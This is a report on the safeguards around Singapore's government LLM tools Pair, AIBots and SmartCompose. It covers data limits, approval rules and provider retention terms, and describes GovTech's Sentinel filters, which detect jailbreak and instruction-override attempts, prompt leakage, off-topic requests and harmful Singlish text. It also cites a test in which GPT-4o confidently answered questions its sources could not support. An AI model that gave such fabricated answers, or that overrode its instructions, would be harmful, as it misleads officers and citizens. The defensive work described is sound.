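# Safety measures in the Singapore government's LLM tools for civil servants: Pair, AIBots and SmartCompose

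## What are Pair, AIBots and SmartCompose, and how did civil servants come to use them?

Pair, AIBots and SmartCompose give Singapore's civil servants access to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse language in response to instructions. Pair is a general assistant similar to ChatGPT. AIBots lets civil servants build their own chatbots, and SmartCompose drafts replies to members of the public. Because civil servants handle confidential papers and a wrong answer may reach a citizen under an agency's name, the government has introduced data limits, approval rules, automated filters and safety tests for the tools.

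The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and runs digital systems for the public sector, built Pair, AIBots and SmartCompose. It started in 2016 with 1,800 employees and had 3,900 by June 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). Pair comes from Open Government Products (OGP), a GovTech division described as independent in a May 2025 Straits Times report carried by Magzter. OGP's quarterly report card, *Pair*, lists eight contributors for the third quarter of 2026. Other GovTech teams built AIBots and SmartCompose.

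Pair runs on commercial models. Open Government Products (OGP) connected it to OpenAI's models and Google's PaLM in 2023 and moved it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to OGP's history of the product. GovTech's *Pair*, an undated product page, describes the models as trained on datasets "contextualised for the Singapore government", but OGP's history mentions no such training. The local knowledge more plausibly comes from the instructions and documents that OGP and individual officers give the models.

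### How a chatbot answers from a leave policy

An LLM writes one piece of text at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learned what is likely from its training text, which almost certainly did not include an agency's internal circulars. If an officer asks how many days of unused leave their agency lets them carry into next year, the model can still produce a fluent answer, but it may describe another employer's rules or rules that don't exist.

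AIBots is meant to close that gap. Suppose a human resources officer wants a chatbot that answers colleagues' questions about leave. As GovTech describes the set-up, she enters a name for the bot, her agency's name, a description and a set of instructions. The instructions form the system prompt, which sets the model's task and limits for every conversation. She might tell the model to answer only from the leave policy, cite the clause, and send colleagues to the human resources desk when the policy doesn't cover their question. She then uploads the policy. GovTech's *AIBots* also suggests that creators try different "creativity levels", and a low one would be sensible for leave rules.

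When a colleague types a question, the platform uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that gives the model relevant passages from chosen documents before it answers. In a typical RAG system, software splits the documents into short passages in advance. It then compares the question with each passage and gives the closest matches to the model, along with the question and the system prompt. None of this retrains the model. If the officer replaces this year's policy with next year's, later answers will be based on the new text.

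The search may miss the relevant clause, or the model may misread a clause that the search found. A system prompt is also just text that the model reads, and the model usually but not always follows it. GovTech presents a question-and-answer bot on human resource policy, "with just the original policy document uploaded", as a good example of how to use AIBots. Elsewhere, however, it warns creators that AIBots handles tables and images poorly and advises them to supply plain text. Leave entitlements are often listed in a table by grade and years of service, so a careful creator would first rewrite the table as sentences.

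Creators can share their bots across a team or agency, so a mistake in the leave bot reaches every colleague who asks the same question, while a mistake in a private Pair chat reaches only one officer at first.

### From prototype to general release

Moses Soh, a product manager at OGP, presented the Pair prototype at the annual Hack for Public Good event in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Cities explore the potential of ChatGPT* (Wray, 2023) reported that the prototype ran on the government's commercial cloud, used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and worked inside Microsoft Office. Soh proposed using it to draft policy papers, summarise news, answer citizens' queries and remove personal details from contracts. OGP was already considering a pilot with up to 150,000 officers, the entire public service.

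The resulting product was a chat website called Pair Chat. Between April and June 2023, OGP built it, tried an early version with seven agencies under a memorandum of understanding, and then opened a beta to 5,000 officers. It also published a guide, Pairwise, to teach officers how to use LLMs. OGP released Pair Chat to all public officers in the third quarter of 2023, less than eight months after Soh's demonstration.

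Not all officers could use Pair from the start. According to OGP's history, schools and SingHealth, a public healthcare group, joined only in the second quarter of 2024. Some officers also work on devices cut off from the internet, which cannot run Pair Chat. OGP launched Pair Intern for them in the third quarter of 2023. Officers email it a file or a link and receive the analysis by email. By March 2024, eleven agencies had joined and 1,100 officers were using it.

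Pair has since grown into a suite of tools. Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* describes Batch Jobs for analysing thousands of inputs at once, templates for government documents, a search tool for public records, and Noms, which turns recordings into minutes. Officers have been able to make custom assistants in Pair since late 2023, and to give them reference documents since the third quarter of 2024. This feature overlaps heavily with AIBots, so officers with no programming skill can now build and share chatbots in either tool.

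The larger change is in where Pair gets its material. At first, officers typed or pasted in whatever they wanted it to work on. Pair Chat added document uploads in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, OGP added connectors that let Pair search an officer's SharePoint files, the web, parliamentary debates, Supreme Court judgments and legislation, so officers no longer select every passage the model reads.

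### Ideas from below, promotion from above

AIBots came out of LaunchPad, a website where officers post problems that AI might solve and vote for those they share. GovTech opened LaunchPad in April 2023, and Microsoft's *GovTech’s LaunchPad ignites AI innovation across Singapore’s Public Sector* later credited it with over 400 ideas and 20 prototypes. GovTech's *AIBots* (2025), a page for developers, still labelled the platform a "proof of concept" in March 2025, although by GovTech's count 40,000 people had already used it. Safeguards suited to a small experiment may not be enough for a service of that size.

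SmartCompose grew out of a meeting in early 2023, when GovTech engineers asked officers of the Housing and Development Board (HDB), the public housing agency, what AI might do for them. *Generating Momentum for AI Adoption in the Public Service* (2025), an article by the government's central AI team in the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS, recounts the discussion. The officers first asked for live translation at service counters and a better way to match buyers and sellers of resale flats. The engineers thought these problems affected only some departments and did not necessarily need AI. Email, however, was a problem at both HDB and other agencies. So many residents were writing in that HDB had moved counter staff to email duty. Most of the messages were similar, but they were slow to answer because each reply drew on a good deal of policy.

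GovTech's tool drafts a reply from selected HDB information and policies, and masks personal data. An officer then handles the draft. ETHOS claims that working from set references ensures "consistent, error-free communication". It is fair to expect consistency, but not freedom from error, because, as with the leave bot, a model given the right policy can still apply it to the wrong case. GovTech's *SmartCompose* dates the launch to April 2024 and describes additional logic checks on whether a citizen qualifies for a scheme. It also mentions trials beyond routine email, for staff appraisals, student testimonials and procurement documents.

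Central promotion also drove much of the adoption. The product teams ran workshops and hands-on sessions for officers. The central AI team supported them with themed campaigns and published a leaderboard of the agencies with the highest AI use, which ETHOS credits with "driving playful competition". The Central Provident Fund Board, which runs the national retirement savings scheme, set its staff's browsers to open Pair automatically. High adoption is therefore weaker evidence that the tools are useful than it would be if officers had sought them out unprompted.

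### How many officers use the tools

Government statements about adoption use several measures, which need to be read separately. The broadest counts everyone who has ever used a tool. In November 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament in a written answer that about 80% of the 150,000 public officers, or roughly 120,000 people, had used Pair Chat (MDDI, 2025). An officer who tried it once in 2023 counts towards that total.

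Regular use is lower. GovInsider's *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good* reports that GovTech's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, said Pair had 55,000 users in 148 agencies in late 2024, and that half of those users were active. An undated GovInsider article, *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*, reports that a third of all civil servants use Pair regularly. By June 2026, GovTech put the share at more than half, but did not say how often counts as "regularly".

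The most precise and most recent figure is OGP's count of 94,559 monthly active users in the third quarter of 2026, down 4% from the previous quarter. If all of them belong to the 150,000, they make up about 63% of that group. One quarter's decline is not enough to show a trend, but it suggests that the steep growth of 2025 has ended.

| Date | Tool | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
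| Late 2024 | Pair | Total users | 55,000 | GovInsider |
| May 2025 | Pair | Total users | About 100,000 | Magzter |
| November 2025 | Pair Chat | Officers who have ever used it | About 80% of 150,000 | MDDI |
| June 2026 | Pair | Regular users | More than half of 150,000 | The Star |
| Third quarter 2026 | Pair | Monthly active users | 94,559 | Open Government Products |
| August to October 2024 | AIBots | Users; bots | 23,500; 6,600 | GovTech |
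| February 2025 | AIBots | Users; bots created | 40,000; 12,000 | GovTech |
| November 2025 | AIBots | Bots created | Over 20,000 | MDDI |
| Undated | SmartCompose | Officers who have adopted it | Over 5,680 | GovTech |

The total of 20,000 bots created is a poor guide to how many are in use, because an officer can make one in 15 minutes and never open it again. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, spoke in May 2025 of "thousands of experimental chatbots". The total still matters for safety because each bot had a creator who chose its instructions.

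GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) credits AIBots and OwnselfGather, a separate tool for building case management systems, with enabling more than 22,000 officers in over 130 agencies to build things. This figure counts builders across both products, so it is not a fall from the 40,000 AIBots users of February 2025.

SmartCompose is by far the smallest of the three, used by 5,680 officers in more than 90 agencies. It is also the only one whose output is written for the public.

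### What was still on offer in 2026

According to OGP, Pair was in active development in the third quarter of 2026. The last dated confirmation that AIBots was current is the award announcement of 3 August 2026. In May, GovTech's *Building better, faster* (2026) also listed AIBots as a current tool for non-technical staff. It still described AIBots as a RAG platform for custom chatbots and did not mention a proof of concept.

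There is less evidence that SmartCompose is still available. The May article doesn't mention it, and the last confirmation is from late July 2026, when GovTech's *For government agencies* still listed it as a ready-to-use writing assistant. By September, GovTech's *AI and Data in Singapore's Government* named Pair among the agency's AI products but not SmartCompose or AIBots. AIBots had won its award only a month earlier, so absence from that list is weak evidence that GovTech has withdrawn a product.

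Pair's position is less settled than its user numbers suggest. At an industry event in May 2026, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the agency was evaluating commercial products as the general AI assistant for officers because the market was moving very fast. GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore’s platform helps agencies find the right tools* (2026) reported the remark but did not specify whether such a product would replace Pair or be used alongside it.

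## What may officers enter into the tools, and which uses need approval?

Officers may enter a document into Pair or AIBots only if its label is no higher than Restricted / Sensitive Normal. The label combines a security scale and a sensitivity scale, and a document must be within the limit on both. The scales are part of Instruction Manual 8 (IM8), the government's internal rules for information technology, which bind every ministry, department, organ of state and statutory board.

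### Two scales and one ceiling

According to GovTech's *Instruction Manual for ICT&SS Management*, last updated in May 2024, agencies set data's security classification by the damage that unauthorised disclosure would do to the agency, national interests or national security. The sensitivity scale, which the government added in November 2018, measures harm to the person or organisation that the data describes. The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee, which inspected agencies' data practices in 2019, gave the examples of vehicle licence data, which may be non-sensitive, and a person's history of infectious disease, which may be highly sensitive.

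A document can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The government's opening position in a trade negotiation might contain no personal data, yet do serious damage if leaked. A clinic's list of tuberculosis patients would hardly threaten national security, but its release could badly hurt the patients. Either document could exceed the ceiling, so an officer can't assume that a file is safe to upload because it holds no state secrets.

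Some government systems have a lower limit than Pair. Glow, for example, is labelled Official (Closed) / Non-sensitive, according to AskGov's *What is the security and sensitivity level of Glow?* The levels above Pair's limit are Sensitive High on the sensitivity scale, and Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) and Confidential on the security scale. The government runs some systems at those levels. GovTech's *FAQs* for its ApplySG platform gave the limit in October 2026 as Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) / Sensitive High. GovTech also listed support for higher levels on its roadmap for AIBots.

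Open Government Products says on GovTech's main website that Pair accepts data classified "Restricted", "Sensitive" and "Normal", as if these were three separate classes. Officers could take "Sensitive" to include Sensitive High, which is above the ceiling.

The rule for public chatbots is much stricter. Officers may use ChatGPT and similar tools with public data only, as Open Government Products explained in March 2025, whereas the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office had approved Pair for data up to the ceiling. Officers therefore may not enter an internal memo into ChatGPT unless the agency has made it public, even if it contains nothing sensitive. The underlying models may be much the same, since Pair has run on OpenAI's models too, but the contract with the provider and the government's control over access are different. An officer who recklessly or intentionally discloses data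 without authorisation can face criminal penalties under the Public Sector (Governance) Act.

### From the laptop to the model

An officer who wants Pair to summarise a report exactly at the ceiling needs the right machine. GovTech's *FAQs* on Pair, dated March 2025, limit access to "non-SE" government laptops and to GoMax iPads connected to a virtual private network. AIBots has similar limits. GovTech's *FAQs* on that platform state that the government's Secure laptops do not support AIBots or other services that use OpenAI's GPT models, and that some agencies must first apply to have their network addresses approved. These restrictions keep outsiders and the most protected machines away from the tools, but they do not limit what an authorised officer types.

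Uploads go through more checks. In March 2025, AIBots accepted files of up to 100MB each and 1GB per batch if they were within the ceiling and had no password or editing restriction. Menlo, a security system on government laptops, could also block files that had no classification. *Government Data Security Policies*, the Singapore government's public summary of IM8's data rules, describes how data-loss tools should work across agencies. The tools should read the security and sensitivity label the user gave a document, warn the user about risky actions, and stop actions that would break the rules.

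A tool of this kind should catch a Confidential file that an officer uploads by mistake. If she has wrongly labelled the file Restricted, the tool would probably let it through unless it also examines the contents. Text that she types into the chat box has no label. GovTech advises officers whose upload fails to copy the contents into a new document and try again. That makes sense for a damaged file, but the new document needs a new label, and an officer in a hurry could choose one that gets the same text past the check.

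Files that are harmless individually can also be sensitive together. For example, the postings of everyone in an agency could reveal how it works, even though one employee's posting may matter little. GovTech's *Generative AI*, the current set of IM8 controls for applications built on these models, requires safeguards against uploads that exceed the limit "individually or collectively". It suggests restricting bulk uploads, asking users to confirm the classification of each file, or prompting them to review large ones. A related control requires internal applications to display the highest permitted label in the interface, preferably at or near the input box. Both measures still depend on the officer's judgement, because what the files would together reveal to an outsider is hard for software to detect.

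### What the provider may keep

The report then goes to a model usually owned by a private company. By February 2023, while Pair was still in development, the government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI to keep government information confidential, according to MDDI's *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT* (2023).

Two members of Parliament questioned the government in January 2024. Tan Wu Meng asked whether it planned to develop its own AI, so that private firms and foreign data centres would not process officers' prompts. Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party asked how the government kept confidential data out of prompts, whether it had signed non-disclosure agreements and with which companies, and how it monitored their compliance. Giam writes in *Preventing disclosure of confidential data through ChatGPT* that he was thinking of reports that Samsung engineers had leaked source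 code by uploading it to ChatGPT.

Josephine Teo, the minister, replied that the government applied its existing rules on classified information to LLMs and managed the risk by type of data:

- The government does not expose highly sensitive applications and data to the internet.
- For uses that involve sensitive data, agencies may adapt open-source models but must run them on government servers and computers.
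- For less sensitive data, commercial companies may own and manage the models. Their service agreements include clauses on not retaining data and limits on using it to train other products or models.

She added that the government screened for sensitive data, gave users visual reminders about data security, enforced compliance through "governance measures", and kept reassessing whether these steps were adequate. She did not name the companies or explain how the government checked that they kept their promises. She may have meant "governance measures" to cover Giam's last question, but she gave no details that an outsider could verify.

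Pair handles Sensitive Normal data on commercial models, so Teo's "sensitive data" probably meant data above the level Pair is allowed to handle. The rules for such data have since loosened. The 2026 controls let agencies send even Confidential data to an outside provider's model through an API, under conditions that are stricter for data with higher security labels.

| Data | Within the ceiling of Pair and AIBots? | Where an outside provider's model may run |
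|---|---|---|
| Restricted or Sensitive Normal | Yes | Singapore recommended, but not required |
| Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) or Sensitive High | No | Singapore, or a service that GovTech has whitelisted |
| Confidential | No | Singapore only |

At all three levels the provider must make a legally binding commitment to "zero data retention". GovTech defines this as a ban on logging, storing or retaining inputs and outputs for more than 24 hours, and on using them to train or improve models. Despite the name, a provider could still keep the officer's report until the next day. Open Government Products advertises Pair as having "no logging by LLM providers", which, taken literally, is a stronger promise than IM8 requires.

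The commitment also has to cover outside services that handle the text before or after the model does. In a chatbot built with retrieval-augmented generation, for example, an embedding service may turn passages into numbers so that software can search them by meaning. If another company runs that service, that company also receives the text. GovTech has obtained commitments centrally for selected models and services, but each product team must still switch on any settings that the terms depend on. If a team doesn't, the provider could keep data for longer than the government intended.

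Open Government Products tells officers who use Pair that their data "is stored on government-issued devices" and that the devices' security measures protect it. This is hard to accept, because an officer who wants a summary has to send the text to a model running elsewhere, even if the original file is on her laptop. The 2023 agreement with Azure OpenAI and the promise about provider logging would both be pointless if the text never left her machine. Device-only storage is implausible for AIBots too, since GovTech lists Amazon's cloud, a MongoDB database and Azure OpenAI among the technologies behind it. The claim about Pair is probably a loose way of saying that officers reach it through government devices, rather than a description of where their prompts go. Limits on the model provider also don't establish how long Pair itself keeps a conversation.

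### The officer answers for the output

The government's rule on responsibility has hardly changed since 2023. In February of that year, Yip Hon Weng, a member of Parliament, asked which reports civil servants would still write without ChatGPT, and how the government would check the accuracy of those written with it. Janil Puthucheary, the minister in charge of GovTech, answered that civil servants would write work containing highly confidential or sensitive information themselves. For everything else, he said, according to MDDI's record, officers remained "directly responsible" for policy decisions and for making documents relevant, accurate and appropriate.

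The ministry emailed guidelines to all civil servants at the start of May 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Public officers allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI* (2023), officers were not to give sensitive information to ChatGPT and similar applications, and had to check all AI-generated work for accuracy and compliance with copyright law. People developing applications for the government were also told to test them for accuracy and robustness.

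By May 2026, members of Parliament were asking about replies to residents, which SmartCompose drafts. MDDI (2026) answered that officers "remain responsible for the replies they draft, even if aided by AI tools", and may not enter sensitive or classified information into unapproved AI systems. The ministry also said that AI tools undergo safety and accuracy testing before officers receive them, but gave no results.

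Under this rule, a resident who receives a wrong answer about a housing grant can hold the agency to it, and the officer can't blame the software. But Ong Li Min and Jason Grant Allen, researchers at Singapore Management University, doubted that the rule was enough. SMU's *ChatGPT will be a tricky puzzle piece in public service* (2023) summarises their July 2023 commentary in The Straits Times as a call for "an array of safeguards and good sense".

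In the longer version, *ChatGPT and the public service*, Ong and Allen (2023) granted that individual responsibility might make matters clearer, but they saw problems once an agency builds the tools into its routine work. Public decisions already suffer from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute that it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. Legal accountability often depends on what a particular person knew or intended, which is harder to establish when an AI system is part of the process. They also expected the number of facts that need checking to grow, and asked whether the user of a tool is qualified to check its output. They wanted guidance tailored to each use, since a mistake in a brainstorming session does far less harm than one in a decision about somebody's application.

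The leave bot is an example of what they were worried about. One officer writes its instructions, another owns the policy, a private company supplies the model, and a colleague forwards the answer to an employee who then books a holiday. If the answer is wrong, the colleague is responsible for what he sent, even though he may have had no way of knowing that the bot had misread a table. Holding him responsible also does nothing to fix the bot.

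Weng Wanyi, director of the National AI Office, replied for the government in *Public service will manage risks of using AI* (Weng, 2023). She agreed that the researchers had identified both the problems and the potential. She pointed to rules on cyber and data security, repeated that every officer remains responsible for their work, and promised extra care with services that interact with the public. She disclosed that Pair, then built on GPT-3.5, had helped improve her letter, but said "we are fully accountable and responsible for it."

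Her letter illustrates the easy case well, in which one official knows the subject, reads the whole text and signs it. It does not address the harder case that Ong and Allen raised, in which responsibility is spread across an organisation. The approval rules for AIBots partly address that case, because they place duties on the person who builds a bot as well as on the people who use it.

### Approval for a leave bot and a legal-advice bot

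What an officer must do before sharing a bot on AIBots depends on the subject and the audience. GovTech's *Getting Started*, a guide updated in April 2025, sets out three rules:

- If the bot does not give high-risk responses, its creator can begin beta testing with a selected group of users.
- If it does, she needs approval from the AI Development Group, a central government body that reviews AI uses. High-risk subjects include health and safety, legal matters, critical infrastructure and security.
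- Before full deployment, meaning release to all users, whether within her agency or across the government, she must seek approval and share her test results.

The first example, the leave-policy bot, uses an ordinary internal document, so the human resources officer checks that the document's label is within the ceiling and uploads it. Questions about annual leave are not on the high-risk list. She can invite, say, ten colleagues to try the bot, and ask them about the cases it is most likely to get wrong, such as part-time staff or leave carried over from another agency. She corrects the bot's instructions, records how often it answered correctly, and submits the results for approval before opening it to the whole agency.

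Suppose an officer in a procurement department wants a bot to advise colleagues on whether a contract clause is enforceable. He uploads only published legislation and court judgments, so he stays within the data ceiling. The bot is still high-risk because of the answers it gives. He must get the AI Development Group's approval before proceeding, and then meet the requirement for approval and test results to release it widely.

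Data classification and use approval are therefore separate tests, and officers must meet both. If the human resources officer added employees' medical records to her leave bot, she could break the data rule even though the subject was low-risk. A colleague could also move the bot into a riskier subject by asking whether the agency can lawfully dismiss someone on maternity leave. Unless the creator has instructed the bot to refuse such questions, it may give legal advice that no one approved.

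Much of this depends on the creator's honesty and judgement. GovTech tells creators that they are responsible for following the guidelines and seeking approval, and that the AIBots team "will only report bot creation details" to the AI Development Group. The group may learn that a bot exists, but the creator initially decides whether its answers are high-risk. The guide also sets no maximum size for a beta group, so someone who wanted to avoid the final approval could keep a popular bot in "testing" for a long time.

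Earlier experience with IM8 gives some reason for caution about self-policing. The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee inspected 336 systems in 94 agencies in 2019 and found at least one instance of non-compliance in about 75% of agencies. The most common failings were in areas such as user access reviews and email encryption, and the inspection predates these tools, so the figure can't be applied directly to AIBots. But the agencies running those systems had IT staff and regular audits, whereas a bot's creator may have no technical training and no one checking their work.

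### How the revised IM8 matches controls to risk

The government has been rewriting IM8 so that a small internal website does not need the same paperwork as a system that keeps an essential service running. GovTech's *About Singapore Government ICT&SS Policy Reform* describes the aim as "differentiated treatment for systems of different risk impact levels". An agency assesses a system's risks, then writes a system security plan listing the controls that apply. GovTech's *About Control Catalog*, updated in February 2026, explains that the same control can be a requirement for a low-risk system but only a guideline for one still in a sandbox.

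GovTech's *System Security Plan (SSP)* provides templates for ten types of system, including generative AI, and divides controls into three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, Level 1 controls are basic precautions that agencies apply according to risk, and Level 2 controls are optional good practice. In the template version of GovTech's *Generative AI*, the rules on outside providers, hosting and approval are Level 0, while upload safeguards, accuracy targets and safety tests are Level 1. An agency that wants to depart from the Level 1 controls must submit a proposal to the AI Development Group.

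The agency's own approving body (the IDSC) or its delegate must approve the security plan for every application before a closed beta. For most applications, the agency then only has to declare the use to the AI Development Group when it deploys. The group must complete a review before deployment if the application is public-facing, serves the national interest or critical infrastructure, or is "agentic", meaning that it can take actions as well as write. SmartCompose would be hard to classify on this wording alone, because its drafts reach the public, but only through an officer.

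These criteria differ from those in the 2025 guide to AIBots, which depended on what a bot's answers were about. Under the newer control's wording, an internal legal-advice bot that takes no actions could qualify for the lighter track, unless it counts as a matter of national interest. The leave bot would need more formal paperwork than before, because somebody would have to approve a security plan before its beta test.

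Both bots may be exempt from the new procedure. The control does not apply to assistants built within the approved boundaries of a "Qualifying Platform"; GovTech treats building these as using AI rather than developing it. GovTech does not name the qualifying platforms there. AIBots and Pair are likely candidates, since it would be unreasonable to require a security plan for every small chatbot an officer makes. If AIBots qualifies, the legal-advice bot needs central approval only if the platform's own boundaries still require it, as the 2025 guide did.

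## How do the automated filters and safety tests work?

Automated checks can examine each message that passes through a tool, while an approval covers the tool as a whole. SmartCompose has some checks of its own. At the housing agency HDB, it drafts from selected policies, masks personal data and leaves the reply to an officer. GovTech also runs two central services for AI applications. Sentinel filters text, and Litmus tests applications for safety.

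### Why the right documents don't guarantee a right answer

Masking software finds personal details such as names and identity numbers and hides or replaces them. This lowers the risk of exposing a resident, but a woman who describes a rare illness and the block she lives in may be identifiable without her name.

The limit on documents is looser than the HDB example suggests. GovTech says SmartCompose also draws on "external trusted sources" and can tailor replies to unique cases, "such as granting exceptions to standard policies". Whether a particular resident deserves an exception can't be determined from a database of standard policies, so an officer who sees an exception in a draft has to check that the agency has agreed to it.

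The ETHOS claim of "error-free" communication looks doubtful beside *Solving Real World Problems in the Public Service with AI* (2025), an article by GovTech's chief technology officer in the same issue. The article describes hallucination, in which a model confidently presents wrong results as correct, as the most common problem with generative AI. It says GovTech has applied known methods of limiting hallucination to its own products, but does not claim to have eliminated it.

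A model can easily misapply the right policy when replying to a long email. Suppose a scheme pays a full grant when both spouses are first-time buyers and half when only one is. A resident mentions midway through her email that her husband sold a flat in 2015. The model could find the right rule, overlook that sentence, and draft a reply promising the full grant. SmartCompose's logic checks on eligibility might catch the mistake, but only if the software has detected the earlier sale.

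In *Know Or Not*, GovTech researchers Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o declines questions that its reference material can't answer. They wrote 331 questions from Singapore material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, and for each question they removed the one fact that answered it from the reference material. The model should have declined every time. In the best set-up, which combined retrieval with strict instructions to rely only on the material supplied, it declined 61% of the questions and answered the other 39%. Only a third of those answers were even partly correct. By these figures, about 87 of the 331 questions received a mostly wrong answer.

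The experiment tested what happens when sources are missing, not how often the model misreads the sources it has. Newer models may also do better than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results still count against the "error-free" claim, because a selected database will sometimes lack the answer to a resident's question.

The officer is the remaining check. According to ETHOS, SmartCompose cut the average time to draft a reply from 20 minutes to 5.4 minutes. Officers presumably save much of that time by not having to look up the policy, but an officer who hasn't looked it up is less likely to notice if the draft leaves out a condition.

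### Sentinel's place between application and model

GovTech uses the word "guardrails" in a strict sense for components separate from the LLM. It also uses the word more loosely, as when it invites AIBots creators to "outline guardrails" in the system prompt. The model may fail to follow an instruction, but a separate filter can block a message before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

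Suppose the leave bot used Sentinel. When a colleague typed a question, the application would send it to Sentinel, which would return a score from each filter the bot's developers had chosen. If every score was below the limit they had set, the application would pass the question to the model. The application could then send the model's answer through the output filters before displaying it.

In a sample result from GovTech, one message scored 0.98 for "jailbreak" (an attempt to make a model break its rules), 0.29 for being off-topic and zero for every kind of harmful language. An application using only the harmful-language filter would have let it through.

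GovTech listed five filters while Sentinel was in closed beta, two of which were not yet fully available:

| Filter | Text it checks | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Input and output | Harmful language in the Singapore context |
| PromptGuard | Input | Jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions |
| Off-Topic | Input | Requests outside the chatbot's purpose |
| System-Prompt-Leakage (planned) | Output | Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions |
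| Cloak (direct integration planned) | Input and output | Personal data |

GovTech also says that Sentinel protects against hallucination, but none of the five filters checks facts. If the leave bot gave the wrong number of leave days, its answer would pass all of them. The filters check text rather than actions, so GovTech's planned suite of AI agents, AI Assistant Desk, needs other controls, such as the agent registry that The Star reported.

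During the beta, GovTech warned developers not to connect Sentinel to live systems and promised a production version in 2025. GovTech's developer page, *Sentinel*, still labelled the tool a "proof of concept" in May 2025. By April 2026, it was part of a central service. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that PlatformAI, GovTech's platform for building AI applications, offers approved commercial models with Sentinel built in.

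### The off-topic filter

A chatbot built for one job will often attempt others. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes computer code on request. The code may be harmless, but the same tendency could lead the leave bot to give unapproved legal advice.

The off-topic filter takes the system prompt and the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is irrelevant to the prompt. It uses the system prompt because a fixed list of banned subjects would not suit every chatbot. A question about income tax, for example, is off-topic for the leave bot but not for a tax bot. The application's owner sets the probability threshold at which the application refuses. In GovTech's internal studies, owners typically chose a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

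The researchers wanted the filter to be ready before a chatbot had any users, so they had no real messages to train it on. They used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, balanced between on-topic and off-topic. They varied the subject, length and style, added random seed words, and included edge cases such as very short or multilingual messages.

They then trained two small models on a subset of these examples. The bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the message into separate sets of numbers and compares them. The cross-encoder reads the two as one text, so it can relate particular words in the message to words in the system prompt. The cross-encoder is usually more accurate on short texts, while the bi-encoder works better on long system prompts. Both take about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor.

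The main test used 17,201 synthetic examples that the researchers had kept out of training. The cross-encoder scored 0.99 on both precision (the share of flagged messages that are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic messages that the filter flags). The bi-encoder scored 0.99 for precision and 0.95 for recall.

Chua and colleagues compared these results with several simpler methods. Measuring each message's similarity to the system prompt, without any special training, caught only 42% of off-topic messages. Comparing each message with six stored examples caught 63%. Instructing GPT-4o in its system prompt to refuse off-topic requests caught 97%, and 94% of the messages it refused were off-topic. The main benefit of the separate filter in this test was therefore fewer false alarms.

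GPT-4o generated both the training examples and the main test, so the results probably overstate the filter's performance. On a test generated by Meta's Llama 3.1, the cross-encoder's precision fell to 0.97 and its recall to 0.94. Real officers may write differently from either model. The experiments also used mostly English and single messages, although a user can drift off-topic over a conversation.

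The filter can also catch some harmful requests, because most of them are unrelated to a chatbot's narrow purpose. On three collections of harmful prompts, the bi-encoder flagged between 86% and 99% of prompts, and the cross-encoder flagged between 74% and 83%. The filter would be little help in Pair's general chat, where almost any subject is allowed. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" means less when the system prompt is very open-ended.

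### What a 1% error rate does to 10,000 messages

Suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1%) are off-topic and 9,900 are legitimate. The 1% is an assumption, as Chua and colleagues give no rate from real use.

With a recall of 0.99, the cross-encoder catches 99 of the 100 off-topic messages and misses one. The number of legitimate messages it wrongly blocks depends on its false-alarm rate. The paper does not report this rate, but it can be calculated from the precision if the test set was evenly balanced. In a test with 100 messages of each kind, the filter would flag 99 off-topic messages and, at a precision of 0.99, one legitimate message. That is a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the filter would wrongly block 99 of the 9,900 legitimate messages.

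The filter therefore blocks 198 messages, half of them legitimate. Its precision falls from 99% in the test to 50% in use only because off-topic messages are much rarer in use. The published scores are rounded, so the true number of wrongly blocked messages could be from about 50 to 150.

The same calculation for other results in the paper, again assuming balanced tests, shows how much small differences in precision matter:

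| Method | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, test written by GPT-4o | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Cross-encoder, test written by Llama 3.1 | 94 | 6 | 288 |
| GPT-4o instructed to refuse | 97 | 3 | 613 |
| Similarity score without training | 42 | 58 | 129 |

A team could raise the threshold to block fewer legitimate messages, but the filter would then miss more off-topic ones. An off-topic question to a leave bot usually does little harm, so asking the user to rephrase may be better than refusing.

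### LionGuard 2 and harmful language

Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, a colloquial English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. Commercial filters can miss insults or threats in local slang, so GovTech built LionGuard to catch them. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which can screen both users' messages and a model's answers.

An OpenAI embedding model first turns the text into 3,072 numbers. A small classifier then scores the text for six kinds of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. For four of these, it also estimates severity, so it can distinguish a demeaning stereotype from a call for violence against a group. A separate score indicates whether the text is safe or unsafe overall.

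The researchers trained the classifier on only 26,207 texts, over three-quarters of them comments from Singaporean online forums. Three commercial LLMs labelled the texts, and the researchers discarded any text on which the models disagreed. They chose these three models from six candidates because their labels agreed best with those of six human annotators. Local data made the largest difference to performance. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 80.3 out of 100, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone.

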